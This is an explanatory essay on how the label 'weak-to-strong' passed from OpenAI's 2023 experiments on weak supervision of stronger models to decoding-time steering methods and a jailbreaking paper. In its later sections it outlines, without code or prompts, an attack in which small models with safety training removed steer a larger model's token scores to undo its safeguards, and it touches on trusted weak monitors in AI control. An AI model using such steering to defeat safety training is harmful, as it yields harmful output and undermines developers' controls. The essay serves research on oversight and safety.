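# How the label "weak-to-strong" spread to jailbreaking and inference-time guidance

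## What weak-to-strong meant in 2023, and how to tell a borrowing from a shared name

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "true" or "false" beside a statement. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues coined the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), after training large language models at OpenAI on the answers of much smaller ones.

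Within months, other researchers were using "weak-to-strong" for methods that involve no such training. In several, a small model is used to steer, correct or attack a large one while the large one generates text. Another method extrapolates from two saved versions of a single model. A literature search for the phrase returns all of these together, without showing which ones drew on the OpenAI experiment.

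### The problem behind the experiment

Companies turn language models into useful assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they preferred. This depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so people would be weak supervisors of a system more capable than themselves. OpenAI had set up a "Superalignment" team earlier in 2023 to work on this problem.

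Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (14 December 2023), summarises the idea as a question: "can small models supervise large models?" OpenAI also released open-source code for the experiment and launched a $10 million grant programme for research on aligning superhuman AI, which gave outsiders the means and a reason to take up the work.

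An older proposal, "sandwiching", put people in the weak role. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) credits the idea to Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which a model outdoes a typical person but not an expert, and non-experts then try to get the model to do the task reliably. Burns and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. Their version needs no human participants, so it is much faster to run, and it works with any pair of models and any task that has known correct answers.

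"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023) also uses the adjective in two senses. The weak-to-strong learning *problem* is the general question of how a weak supervisor can oversee a much more capable model. Weak-to-strong *generalization* is the narrower observation that a student can outperform the model that labelled its data. A later author could therefore take up the problem without using the experiment behind that observation.

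### The experiment step by step

The procedure rests on fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of an already trained ("pretrained") model on a particular task. It runs as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. For the language tasks they used half of each dataset for this. The small model is now the weak supervisor, and its accuracy on test questions is the weak performance.
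2. The weak supervisor answers the questions in the other half of the data, which it has not seen. Its answers, mistakes included, become the weak labels.
3. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This model is the student.
4. They fine-tune the same large model separately on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with the supervision.

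The weak model's score and the ceiling mark the two ends of a scale. Burns and colleagues express the student's position on that scale as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak model answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matched the weak model would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1.

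The ratio can fall outside that range. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to supervise Alibaba's Qwen-14B. On a set of science questions, the supervisor scored 64.7%, the ceiling was 93.4%, and the student reached 77.9% with plain fine-tuning, a PGR of 46%. On a reading-comprehension set, the student scored 62.2% under one variant of the training, below its supervisor's 64.9%, which gave a PGR of minus 11%.

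PGR can also exceed 100%. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), a student scored 21.2% on 500 mathematics problems where the ceiling was 19.6%, for a PGR of about 120%. On a larger set of problems, the same method's PGR was just under 99%. On the 500-problem set, each problem was worth 0.2 points of accuracy and the gap between weak model and ceiling was 8.2 points, so a single problem could move the PGR by more than two percentage points. A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the weak model, student and ceiling scores.

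### The results of 2023

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had learned to predict text but had not been further trained as assistants. Pretraining the largest model used about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. They tried the procedure on 22 language datasets, converted into yes-or-no questions, and on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move. They also tried it on reward modelling, the part of chatbot training in which a model learns to predict which of two answers a human rater preferred.

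In nearly every combination the student beat its supervisor, by widely varying margins. Results were best on the language tasks. When GPT-4 learned from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, it typically recovered about half of the gap, according to the paper's introduction, but the detailed results give a median of about 25% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. Adding a "confidence loss" to the training objective raised that median to nearly 80%. This loss mixes the weak label with the student's own current answer, so that the student can keep its answer when the two conflict. For the largest students, their own answer eventually received three quarters of the weight.

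Results on chess were more mixed. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew. Training a series of intermediate-sized models, each on labels from the one before, helped. On reward modelling, the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Reward modelling is the task closest to how companies align their assistants, and Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

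A student could simply learn to copy its supervisor, errors included, which would give a PGR of zero. To explain why students do better than this, Burns and colleagues favour the idea that pretraining has already given the large model good internal representations of the task, so the weak labels need only draw out an existing ability. They also found that larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, which fits this explanation.

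In a side experiment in 2023, Burns and colleagues tested weak supervision without changing the strong model's weights. They put a handful of examples with weak labels into the large model's prompt and let it answer from those. For the largest models, this few-shot prompting was competitive with plain fine-tuning on weak labels, and sometimes did better. The researchers cautioned that it might be a poorer guide to the future than fine-tuning, because the models had probably seen many of the tasks in some form during pretraining.

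"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons its setup could make the results look too good. Future models may be very good at imitating human errors because they have learned from so much human text, whereas the large models of 2023 had no comparable training on the output of small models. The pretraining data also already contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks, while superhuman answers may not appear in any training data.

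Work in 2025 refined the design on several of these points. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained the weak model on clean photographs and had it label corrupted ones. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that the weak model gets some questions right that the ceiling model gets wrong, so the attainable ceiling is about three points above the usual estimate. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that a student's possible gain shrinks as it imitates its supervisor more closely.

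The template was still in use in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of agents built on Anthropic's Claude try to raise the PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods by hand. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best ideas to Anthropic's production training, the improvement was within the noise.

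### Five tests for a borrowing

Five questions help establish what a paper with "weak-to-strong" in its title took from the 2023 work. The table lists them with the answers for Lang and colleagues' paper, which is an easy case.

| Test | Question | Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Does the paper cite Burns and colleagues, and for what? | Yes, for the problem, the procedure and the code |
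| Roles | Does the weak model's output train the strong one? | Yes, on questions the strong model probably cannot answer by itself |
| Measure | Do the researchers compare the result with the weak model and a ceiling? | Yes, and they report PGR |
| Purpose | Is the work about supervising stronger systems? | Yes, future superhuman models |
| Ancestry | Does the method already follow from earlier work? | Only in its additions, such as a label-smoothing technique from semi-supervised learning |

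The roles test sorts most cases. Many methods let a small model influence a large one during decoding, when the large model repeatedly chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word). This is called inference-time guidance, and it changes the large model's output but not its weights. Researchers were building such methods before anyone called them weak-to-strong. Under a strict reading, they fail the roles test because the strong model learns nothing from the weak one. The few-shot experiment of 2023 is a borderline case. It also left the weights unchanged, but the weak model supplied labelled examples for the strong model to learn from rather than adjusting its next token.

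The name "PGR" is a useful sign that a paper passes the measure test, but a paper can pass without it by reporting the weak model's score, the student's score and the ceiling. Papers on guidance often compare the large model with and without the guidance, which measures the effect of the guidance instead. The ceiling separates the loss caused by weak supervision from other losses. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) illustrates this with reward models tested on unfamiliar kinds of data. Models trained on correct labels from the original data already scored 5.22 points lower than models trained on the new kind. Weak supervision added between 0.23 and 2.83 points to that shortfall, depending on the method. Without a ceiling, readers would have attributed the whole loss to weak labels.

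Purpose is easier to fake, or at least overstate, because anyone can add a sentence about superhuman AI to an introduction. The experiments are a better guide because they show whether the researchers used a supervisor that is really worse at the task than the system it supervises. A shared purpose also doesn't prove that later work borrowed from the OpenAI paper, since the sandwiching work had the same purpose a year before that paper appeared.

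The ancestry test also applies to the template. Knowledge distillation and semi-supervised learning had long trained one model on another's labels, and the confidence loss resembles a technique from 2004. Burns and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the student was at least as capable as its teacher, but those students started from random weights and also had access to correct labels. The 2023 paper contributed a pretrained student that was far more capable than its teacher and received only the teacher's labels, along with a ceiling to judge it by. If a later method lacks those features and follows directly from older work on steering, it may have taken its motive or name from the OpenAI paper, but hardly its mechanism.

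The answers lead to one of three verdicts:

- *Template borrowed*: the researchers reuse the experiment, with weak labels, a strong model trained on them, and a comparison with both the weak model and a ceiling.
- *Idea borrowed*: the researchers credit Burns and colleagues with the thought that a weaker model can supervise or improve a stronger one, and carry it out by other means.
- *Name shared*: the words are the same, and the paper contains neither the design nor an acknowledged debt to the idea.

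When the tests conflict, roles and measure should count for more because they concern what the researchers did. Citation and purpose depend heavily on how the researchers chose to present their work.

### Citations as evidence

A missing citation does not prove that a paper was independent of earlier work, because scientists often credit a discovery by name alone. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) searched the full text of physics papers for catchphrases tied to particular discoveries, and counted a "hidden citation" wherever the phrase appeared without a reference to the founding work. On average they found 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one. For three of the four topics they traced in detail, around 60% of the papers with a hidden citation cited another work that did cite the original.

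Hidden citations only arise, though, when experts connect a phrase with one particular paper. In the study by Meng and colleagues, "quantum discord" was specific enough but "quantum mechanics" was not. "Weak-to-strong generalization" plausibly qualifies, because it is the title of the paper that introduced it. "Weak-to-strong" alone is much less likely to qualify, since it had other technical meanings before 2023 and is an obvious name for any method in which a small model acts on a large one. An author who used it without a reference in early 2024 may have been alluding to OpenAI's paper or may have chosen the same words independently. So "name shared" is a judgment about the published text, and the authors may still have read OpenAI's paper.

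A paper may also cite work that barely influenced it. For *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues asked 9,380 researchers how much particular references had influenced their own papers. For 54% of the references, the answer was "minor" or "very minor", where "very minor" meant that the paper would have been much the same without the reference. More heavily cited works were more likely to have had a major influence, but the estimated chance was still only 15.6% for a work with a thousand citations, compared with 6.2% for a work with one.

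Timing is part of the reason. The authors knew of about 58% of the references before the project or in its early stages, and found the rest once the research was well under way. A team could therefore already have a working decoding method when it finds the OpenAI paper, and cite the paper in its introduction to explain why the method matters. A citation for the training procedure, a baseline or the metric is stronger evidence of borrowing, because the experiments themselves then use the earlier work.

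## How small models steered large ones before the method was called weak-to-strong

The inference-time guidance methods called "weak-to-strong" follow fairly clearly from earlier work. Researchers had been steering large language models with small ones since at least 2021. By October 2023, two months before OpenAI's experiment appeared, they had the arithmetic that these methods later relied on and a theory of why it works.

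### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$P(\text{token}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{token}}}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

The software running the model then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

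Anyone who can see a model's scores can change them before choosing the next token, for instance by combining them with the scores of another model with the same vocabulary. Adding two models' scores is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, so a token ranks high only if both models give it a high probability. Subtracting a model's scores penalises the tokens to which that model gives high probabilities. The result is the same with logits or log-probabilities, because a model's logits and log-probabilities differ by the same constant for every token, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes that constant.

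A made-up example shows how this can change a model's answer. The prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Which". An untuned model has only learned to continue text, and quiz questions often come in lists, so "Which" is a likely next token because it could start another question. A tuned copy of the small model usually answers the question, but with the wrong city.

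| | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | "Which" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large untuned model, probability | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Small untuned model, probability | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Small tuned model, probability | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability difference, tuned minus untuned | +0.81 | +0.81 | −1.79 |
| Large model's log-probability plus the difference | −0.11 | −1.49 | −2.48 |
| Combined probability after rescaling | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

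If the most probable token is always chosen, the large model alone writes "Which", the small tuned model writes "Sydney", and the combination writes "Canberra". Tuning multiplied the small model's probability for each city by 2.25 and cut its probability for "Which" to a sixth. The small model already gave Sydney a higher probability than Canberra before tuning, so the subtraction cancels that error and the choice between the cities depends on the large model. An error that the small model learned during tuning would not cancel, and would push the large model in the wrong direction.

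### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used this kind of arithmetic to make a model's text less toxic. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million online comments that no human rater had marked as toxic, and another on about 160,000 comments that at least half the raters had. They named the two copies the "expert" and the "anti-expert", and drew each token from

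$$\text{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\right)$$

Here *z* stands for the unmodified base model's scores, *z*⁺ for the expert's and *z*⁻ for the anti-expert's. The number α sets the steering strength and was 2 in the toxicity experiments.

Liu and colleagues gave the base model, GPT-2 Large, 10,000 harmless prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. An automatic classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the prompts. With an expert and anti-expert built from the smallest GPT-2, that share fell to 11.8%. A pair built from GPT-2 Large itself did no better, at 12.8%. Training the base model further on non-toxic web text instead reduced the share only to 36.0%.

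Steering with the small pair made the text somewhat less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another language model, rose from 25 for the unsteered model to 38 with the small pair and 32 with the large pair. But small steering models took little compute to train, and they also worked on models whose weights were private. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, and cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

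DExperts therefore already used small models to change a larger model's output at each token. It differs from the three-token example in that Liu and colleagues tuned both small models, in opposite directions, instead of comparing a tuned model with its untuned original.

### The small model as a bad example

In October 2022, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, found a use for a small model with no tuning at all. Large models often produce repetitive or rambling text, and small models do so even more. Li and colleagues therefore looked for text that a large model, the "expert", rated much more highly than a small one, the "amateur":

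$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(\text{text}) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(\text{text})$$

Used alone, this difference can give nonsense tokens high scores. In one example, the large model assigned the junk token "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, but the small model assigned it a far lower one, so it outscored the correct continuation. Li and colleagues therefore allowed only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token. Without this rule, a score for how closely the output resembled human writing fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

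Human judges preferred text from contrastive decoding for its coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws at random from the more probable tokens. Contrastive decoding worked best when the two models differed greatly in size. Li and colleagues paired two models from Meta's OPT family, one with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 125 million.

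The small model is useful here because of its faults, and the formula pushes the large model away from them. This is almost the reverse of supervision, in which the weak model's answers are the target. Li and colleagues also suggested contrasting an early checkpoint of a model with a later one. In 2024, other researchers used the label weak-to-strong for a similar idea, extrapolating between checkpoints.

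### Why the difference acts as a reward

The theory came from research on training models with human preferences, where a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) measures how good answer *y* is for prompt *x*. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, partly because the reward may be unreliable for unfamiliar text. The tuned model π should then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

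where π_ref is the untuned model and β sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best possible π in a few steps. Writing out the KL term and dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

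$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total over all answers, Z(*x*), makes it one:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(*x*). Nothing about π can change Z(*x*), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best tuned model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

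$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log\pi^{*}(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\right]$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. Apart from that term and the factor β, the reward is the tuned model's log-probability for an answer minus the untuned model's. In the Australian example, with β equal to 1, this difference is 0.81 for each city and −1.79 for "Which".

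Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula for π* to earlier work, going back to a 2007 paper on reinforcement learning for control. Their advance was to use the rearranged formula to train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Emulated fine-tuning

Five of the six people behind that paper soon used the reward for something else. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, took the reward implied by a small tuned and untuned pair and put it into the formula for π*, with a *large* untuned model as the starting point. The result, which they published in October 2023, is

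$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{small, untuned}}(y|x)}$$

Taking logarithms gives the calculation in the three-token example. It approximates how the large model would behave if developers had tuned it with the small model's reward. Mitchell and colleagues named the general method "emulated fine-tuning" and called the version with a large untuned model and a pair of small models "up-scaling".

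The formula applies to whole answers, but a language model generates one token at a time, so Mitchell and colleagues approximated it by rescaling the probabilities at every step. They also point out that any fine-tuned model can count as the optimum for *some* reward, however it was trained. The method therefore applies widely, but this does not guarantee that the reward is a good one.

"An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models" examines which abilities come from pretraining and which from fine-tuning. In one example, the models are asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model responds with a place but gets the city wrong, while the large untuned model has the right facts but does not answer what was asked. Combined, they produce the right city.

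Across three model families and two sets of prompts, up-scaling achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that came from replacing the small tuned model with the large tuned one. GPT-4 checked the facts. On a sample of 100 answers, it agreed with human checkers only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained an error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, which suggests that the human checkers were less reliable.

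Mitchell and colleagues calculated the 70% figure by scoring the small tuned model as 0 and the large tuned model as 1, which they described as essentially lower and upper bounds. Burns and colleagues introduced the same calculation two months later as "performance gap recovered". This matters for the measure test because a later decoding paper could report a share of the gap between a weak model and a ceiling without having taken the idea from OpenAI.

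Mitchell and colleagues also showed that users could adjust a model's behaviour while it ran. They tuned one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed the two rewards in different proportions. Changing the proportions shifted the balance between the two goals without further training.

### Proxy-tuning and the OpenAI citation

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) appeared in January 2024, a month after OpenAI's paper, so its researchers could have borrowed from it. Their formula adds the difference between a small tuned model and its untuned original to a large model's scores:

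$$\text{softmax}\left(z_{\text{large}} + z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}}\right)$$

They took this equation from DExperts, with α set to 1, and kept the terms "expert" and "anti-expert" for the small models. The new name, "proxy-tuning", reflects the aim of tuning a small model as a stand-in for a large one that developers cannot afford to tune or whose weights they cannot see. The researchers mention that a 2019 paper on machine translation briefly explored combining scores, and note that Mitchell and colleagues apply the same equation.

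In the main experiment, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models steered the untuned 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. This closed 88% of the gap between the untuned large model and Meta's tuned version, averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. In a separate experiment on school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for the task raised the large model's accuracy by 44.3 percentage points.

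The 88% is not directly comparable with a PGR because its zero point is the untuned large model instead of the weak one. An untuned model can score badly just because it doesn't answer in the expected way. When asked for actors who began their careers on Broadway, the untuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 repeated the question until it reached the length limit. A small tuned model can correct this behavior even if it contains little information about actors.

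The first version of *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* did not cite the OpenAI paper by Burns and colleagues. A revised version does, in an added experiment on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose weights are private. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about recent news. To create the expert, they continued pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on articles retrieved for those questions, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Steering GPT-3.5 with the original Llama 2 and this expert raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. Because both small models were weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers described the gain as "an instance of weak-to-strong generalization," citing Burns and colleagues.

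The description fits only loosely. GPT-3.5 was not trained on the small expert model's answers, and it was already 17 points ahead of that model before any steering, so steering was not what put it ahead. The experiment also had no ceiling, which would have required a copy of GPT-3.5 trained on the same news. It shares with OpenAI's work the broader observation that a weaker model can hold information a stronger one can use. The citation redescribes a result from an existing method and is not evidence of where the method came from.

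### What a later method could still have borrowed

Steering a large model with the difference between two small ones predates the work of Burns and colleagues, as does the claim that this difference works as a reward. Neither idea can have originated there, even when later papers cite that work. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses the difference to choose between candidate continuations and names proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning as the most closely related work.

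Such a paper could still have taken its purpose from OpenAI. The four earlier projects aimed to reduce toxicity, improve text quality, separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, and avoid the computation needed to tune large models. None of them set out to test whether a weak overseer can supervise a more capable system, and small models were attractive mostly because they required less compute. A researcher who applied the old equation to supervision would be doing something new, and could fairly credit Burns and colleagues for the idea.

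Resemblance between two decoding methods is also weak evidence that one influenced the other. Mitchell and colleagues derived the DExperts equation (with α = 1) from the theory of preference training, and their October 2023 paper does not cite DExperts. They may have known of it, since they cite contrastive decoding, and Li and colleagues, who introduced that method, name DExperts as the work closest to their own. But their derivation does not depend on it. If two groups could reach the same formula by different routes, later authors could have reached it by either one, with or without OpenAI's paper in mind.

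The technique has also continued under other names. In *ThinkOmni*, Guan, Tu and colleagues (2026) group contrastive decoding and proxy-tuning as "guidance decoding" and write both with one formula, which takes a base model's scores and adds a weighted difference between two other sets of scores. They used a text-only reasoning model to guide one that also handles images and sound, and raised the guided model's accuracy on a set of visual mathematics problems from 25.0% to 32.9%.

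## Weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which shares the name but does not cite the source

*Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, a security paper, was one of the earliest to apply the label to a decoding method. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce output that its safety training should prevent. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that small models can undermine a larger open model's safety training during decoding. They posted the first version on 30 January 2024, about seven weeks after OpenAI's paper, and the final version appeared in the 2025 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

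### What the two versions cite

Neither version cites Burns and colleagues, though the team was following new work closely. Its first version cites proxy-tuning, which had appeared earlier the same month, and several other papers from December 2023 and January 2024. One of these, *AI Control* by Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023), covers how developers can safely use a strong model they do not trust, partly by having a weaker, trusted model check its work. OpenAI was studying a similar problem. At least one of the seven had probably heard of the OpenAI paper by late January, but the reference list does not confirm this.

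The ICML version is better evidence, because the researchers had more than a year to cite Burns and colleagues, by then the obvious reference for the phrase, and still did not. They did add an overview of methods for aligning models during decoding, including several from 2024. Most likely they did not see OpenAI's experiment as part of their method's background, wherever the name came from.

Zhao and colleagues do cite the work on steering that preceded the label. The first version of their paper cites DExperts, contrastive decoding, emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning. In the ICML version, they contrast their attack with research that uses decoding to make models safer, and write that they "weaponize" this kind of intervention.

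### The five tests

| Test | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Citation | No reference to Burns and colleagues in either version |
| Roles | The small models influence the large model's output, but it learns nothing from them |
| Measure | A comparison with the small model, but no PGR |
| Purpose | Exposing a weakness in existing safety training |
| Ancestry | Follows from steering methods published between 2021 and January 2024 |

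Only the measure test is close. The researchers recorded how often the attack succeeded and how harmful the answers were, using automatic scores and human raters. One of their baselines was a large model whose safety training they had removed directly. This resembles a ceiling, since it shows how a large model behaves when the attack doesn't go through a small one. But they treated it as a rival attack, not as the top of a scale, and none of their measures is a share of a gap. The verdict is *name shared* because they didn't cite the source or train on weak labels.

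The one real parallel is that in both cases the large model went beyond the small model guiding it and contributed abilities that the small one lacked. The steered large model gave more detailed and more harmful answers than the small model steering it, and OpenAI's students outperformed their supervisors. Zhao and colleagues also measured how closely the large model's answers resembled the small model's, much as Burns and colleagues had checked how often students repeated their supervisors' mistakes.

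But emulated fine-tuning already had the same pattern, so a team building on that work would have inherited the parallel without reading anything from OpenAI.

OpenAI used small models to stand in for human overseers. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking has nearly the opposite purpose, using them to defeat controls that developers have already put in place. Both teams present their work as a contribution to safety, and Zhao and colleagues propose an initial defence as well as an attack. They tested models with ordinary safety training, not models trained on weak labels, so their results don't show whether weak supervision produces safety that is easy to undo.

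Burns and colleagues had left open a question of roughly that kind. For future work, they suggested testing whether a reward model trained on weak labels would hold up when reinforcement learning pushes another model to score as highly as possible on it. A security paper that took up this question would have had a much stronger claim to the name "weak-to-strong".

### An echo or plain English

Timing is the main reason to think that the title echoes OpenAI's. The company had publicised its paper widely, and at least four more papers with "weak-to-strong" in their titles followed in February 2024. Two of them, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) and *Vision Superalignment*, by Guo, Chen and colleagues, used the full phrase "weak-to-strong generalization". The other two replaced "generalization". The full title of *Superfiltering*,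 by Li, Zhang and colleagues, includes "weak-to-strong data filtering", and an early title of *Aligner*, by Ji, Chen and colleagues, included "weak-to-strong correction". So many similar titles in one month are unlikely to be a coincidence. "Weak-to-strong jailbreaking" fits the second pattern, although the cluster does not show where any particular title came from.

It is also possible that the name was simply meant as a short description of small models acting on a large one. "Weak" and "strong" are an old pair of terms in machine learning. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) traces the idea of turning a weak learner into a strong one back to boosting, a technique from the 1990s that combines many models, each only slightly better than guessing, into one accurate model.

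The wording of the jailbreaking paper supports this second reading. Zhao and colleagues use "weak" to mean small and "strong" to mean large. They describe versions of the attack by the models' parameter counts, and treat a bigger size difference as a more extreme case of weak-to-strong. Burns and colleagues also varied size, but in their experiment a supervisor was weak because it scored lower on the task. By that standard, the name hardly fits the attack. The attacker measures success by how often a model complies with harmful requests, and even before any steering, the small model with its safety training removed complied more often than the large, safe one.

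A second paper from the same period shows that the name was optional. *Emulated Disalignment: Safety Alignment for Large Language Models May Backfire!*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, appeared in February 2024. Its title does not contain the label, and its first word recalls emulated fine-tuning instead. Three months later, its first author, Zhanhui Zhou, was also first author of the paper on weak-to-strong search. That paper cites Burns and colleagues for the idea of weak-to-strong generalization, and groups *Emulated Disalignment* with proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning. It does not cite the jailbreaking paper, so nothing in its references suggests that the label came from there.

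Two titles by one researcher are thin evidence about what another team was thinking. The wording still seems more likely to be an echo, perhaps one that the team did not consciously connect with a source. An echo would explain the words in the title but would not change the conclusion that the method came from earlier work on steering.

### Where other researchers place the paper

Surveys of jailbreaking classify the paper by how the attack works or by the weakness it exploits. In *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) first divide attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. They put this one among "white-box" attacks, which require access to the model's internals, in a subgroup based on logits. That subgroup also includes an attack that alters ordinary decoding settings and one that suppresses refusals. Yi and colleagues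 keep the name "weak-to-strong attack" but do not connect it with OpenAI's experiment.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the gap in safety training they exploit. It places an attack matching the one by Zhao and colleagues under "mismatched generalization", meaning that a model's abilities extend to situations its safety training did not cover. The discussion of this attack therefore contains the words "weak", "stronger" and "generalization", but "generalization" here refers to a failure of safety training, whereas in weak-to-strong generalization it refers to a student's success.

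Research on steering models towards better behaviour also cites the jailbreaking paper. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) lists it directly before the paper on weak-to-strong search. The list is alphabetical, and Zhao comes just before Zhou, so the placement doesn't show that the two papers were grouped by topic.

Broader surveys use OpenAI's definition of weak-to-strong generalization, which excludes the jailbreaking attack. *AI Alignment* (2023) uses it in a passage that must have been added after the paper's first version, from October 2023. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) also uses it and credits OpenAI with introducing the idea.

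*What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) defines the weak-to-strong paradigm more broadly, including both training on weak labels and "test-time alignment", in which a weak model helps a strong one while it is running. It gives weak-to-strong search and Aligner as examples of the second kind. The jailbreaking paper would fit there by mechanism, since its small models influence a large one without retraining it. But the category is for methods that improve alignment, so an attack that removes alignment doesn't belong in it.

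One would expect Ye and colleagues to cite the jailbreaking paper if researchers considered it part of the literature on weak-to-strong generalization, because their study applied OpenAI's template to safety. In one experiment, a small version of GPT-2 learned to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones and then labelled examples for a medium-sized version. The small model scored 0.725, the medium-sized student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, which gives a PGR of 0.18. Combining several weak supervisors by vote raised the student's score to 0.754, but it raised the supervisors' score slightly more, so the PGR fell to 0.17.

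Ye and colleagues also trained models to write less toxic text. The average toxicity score was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. They report a PGR of 0.373, but this is the share of the gap that the student did not close. Their own formula gives about 0.63 for these scores.

These experiments pass the roles and measure tests that the attack fails, even though both papers concern safety and have "weak-to-strong" in their titles. Ye and colleagues mention jailbreaks as a threat to aligned models, but they cite a different paper and do not include the weak-to-strong jailbreaking paper in their references. The overview of inference-time methods in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) also omits it, though it covers emulated fine-tuning, proxy-tuning and weak-to-strong search.

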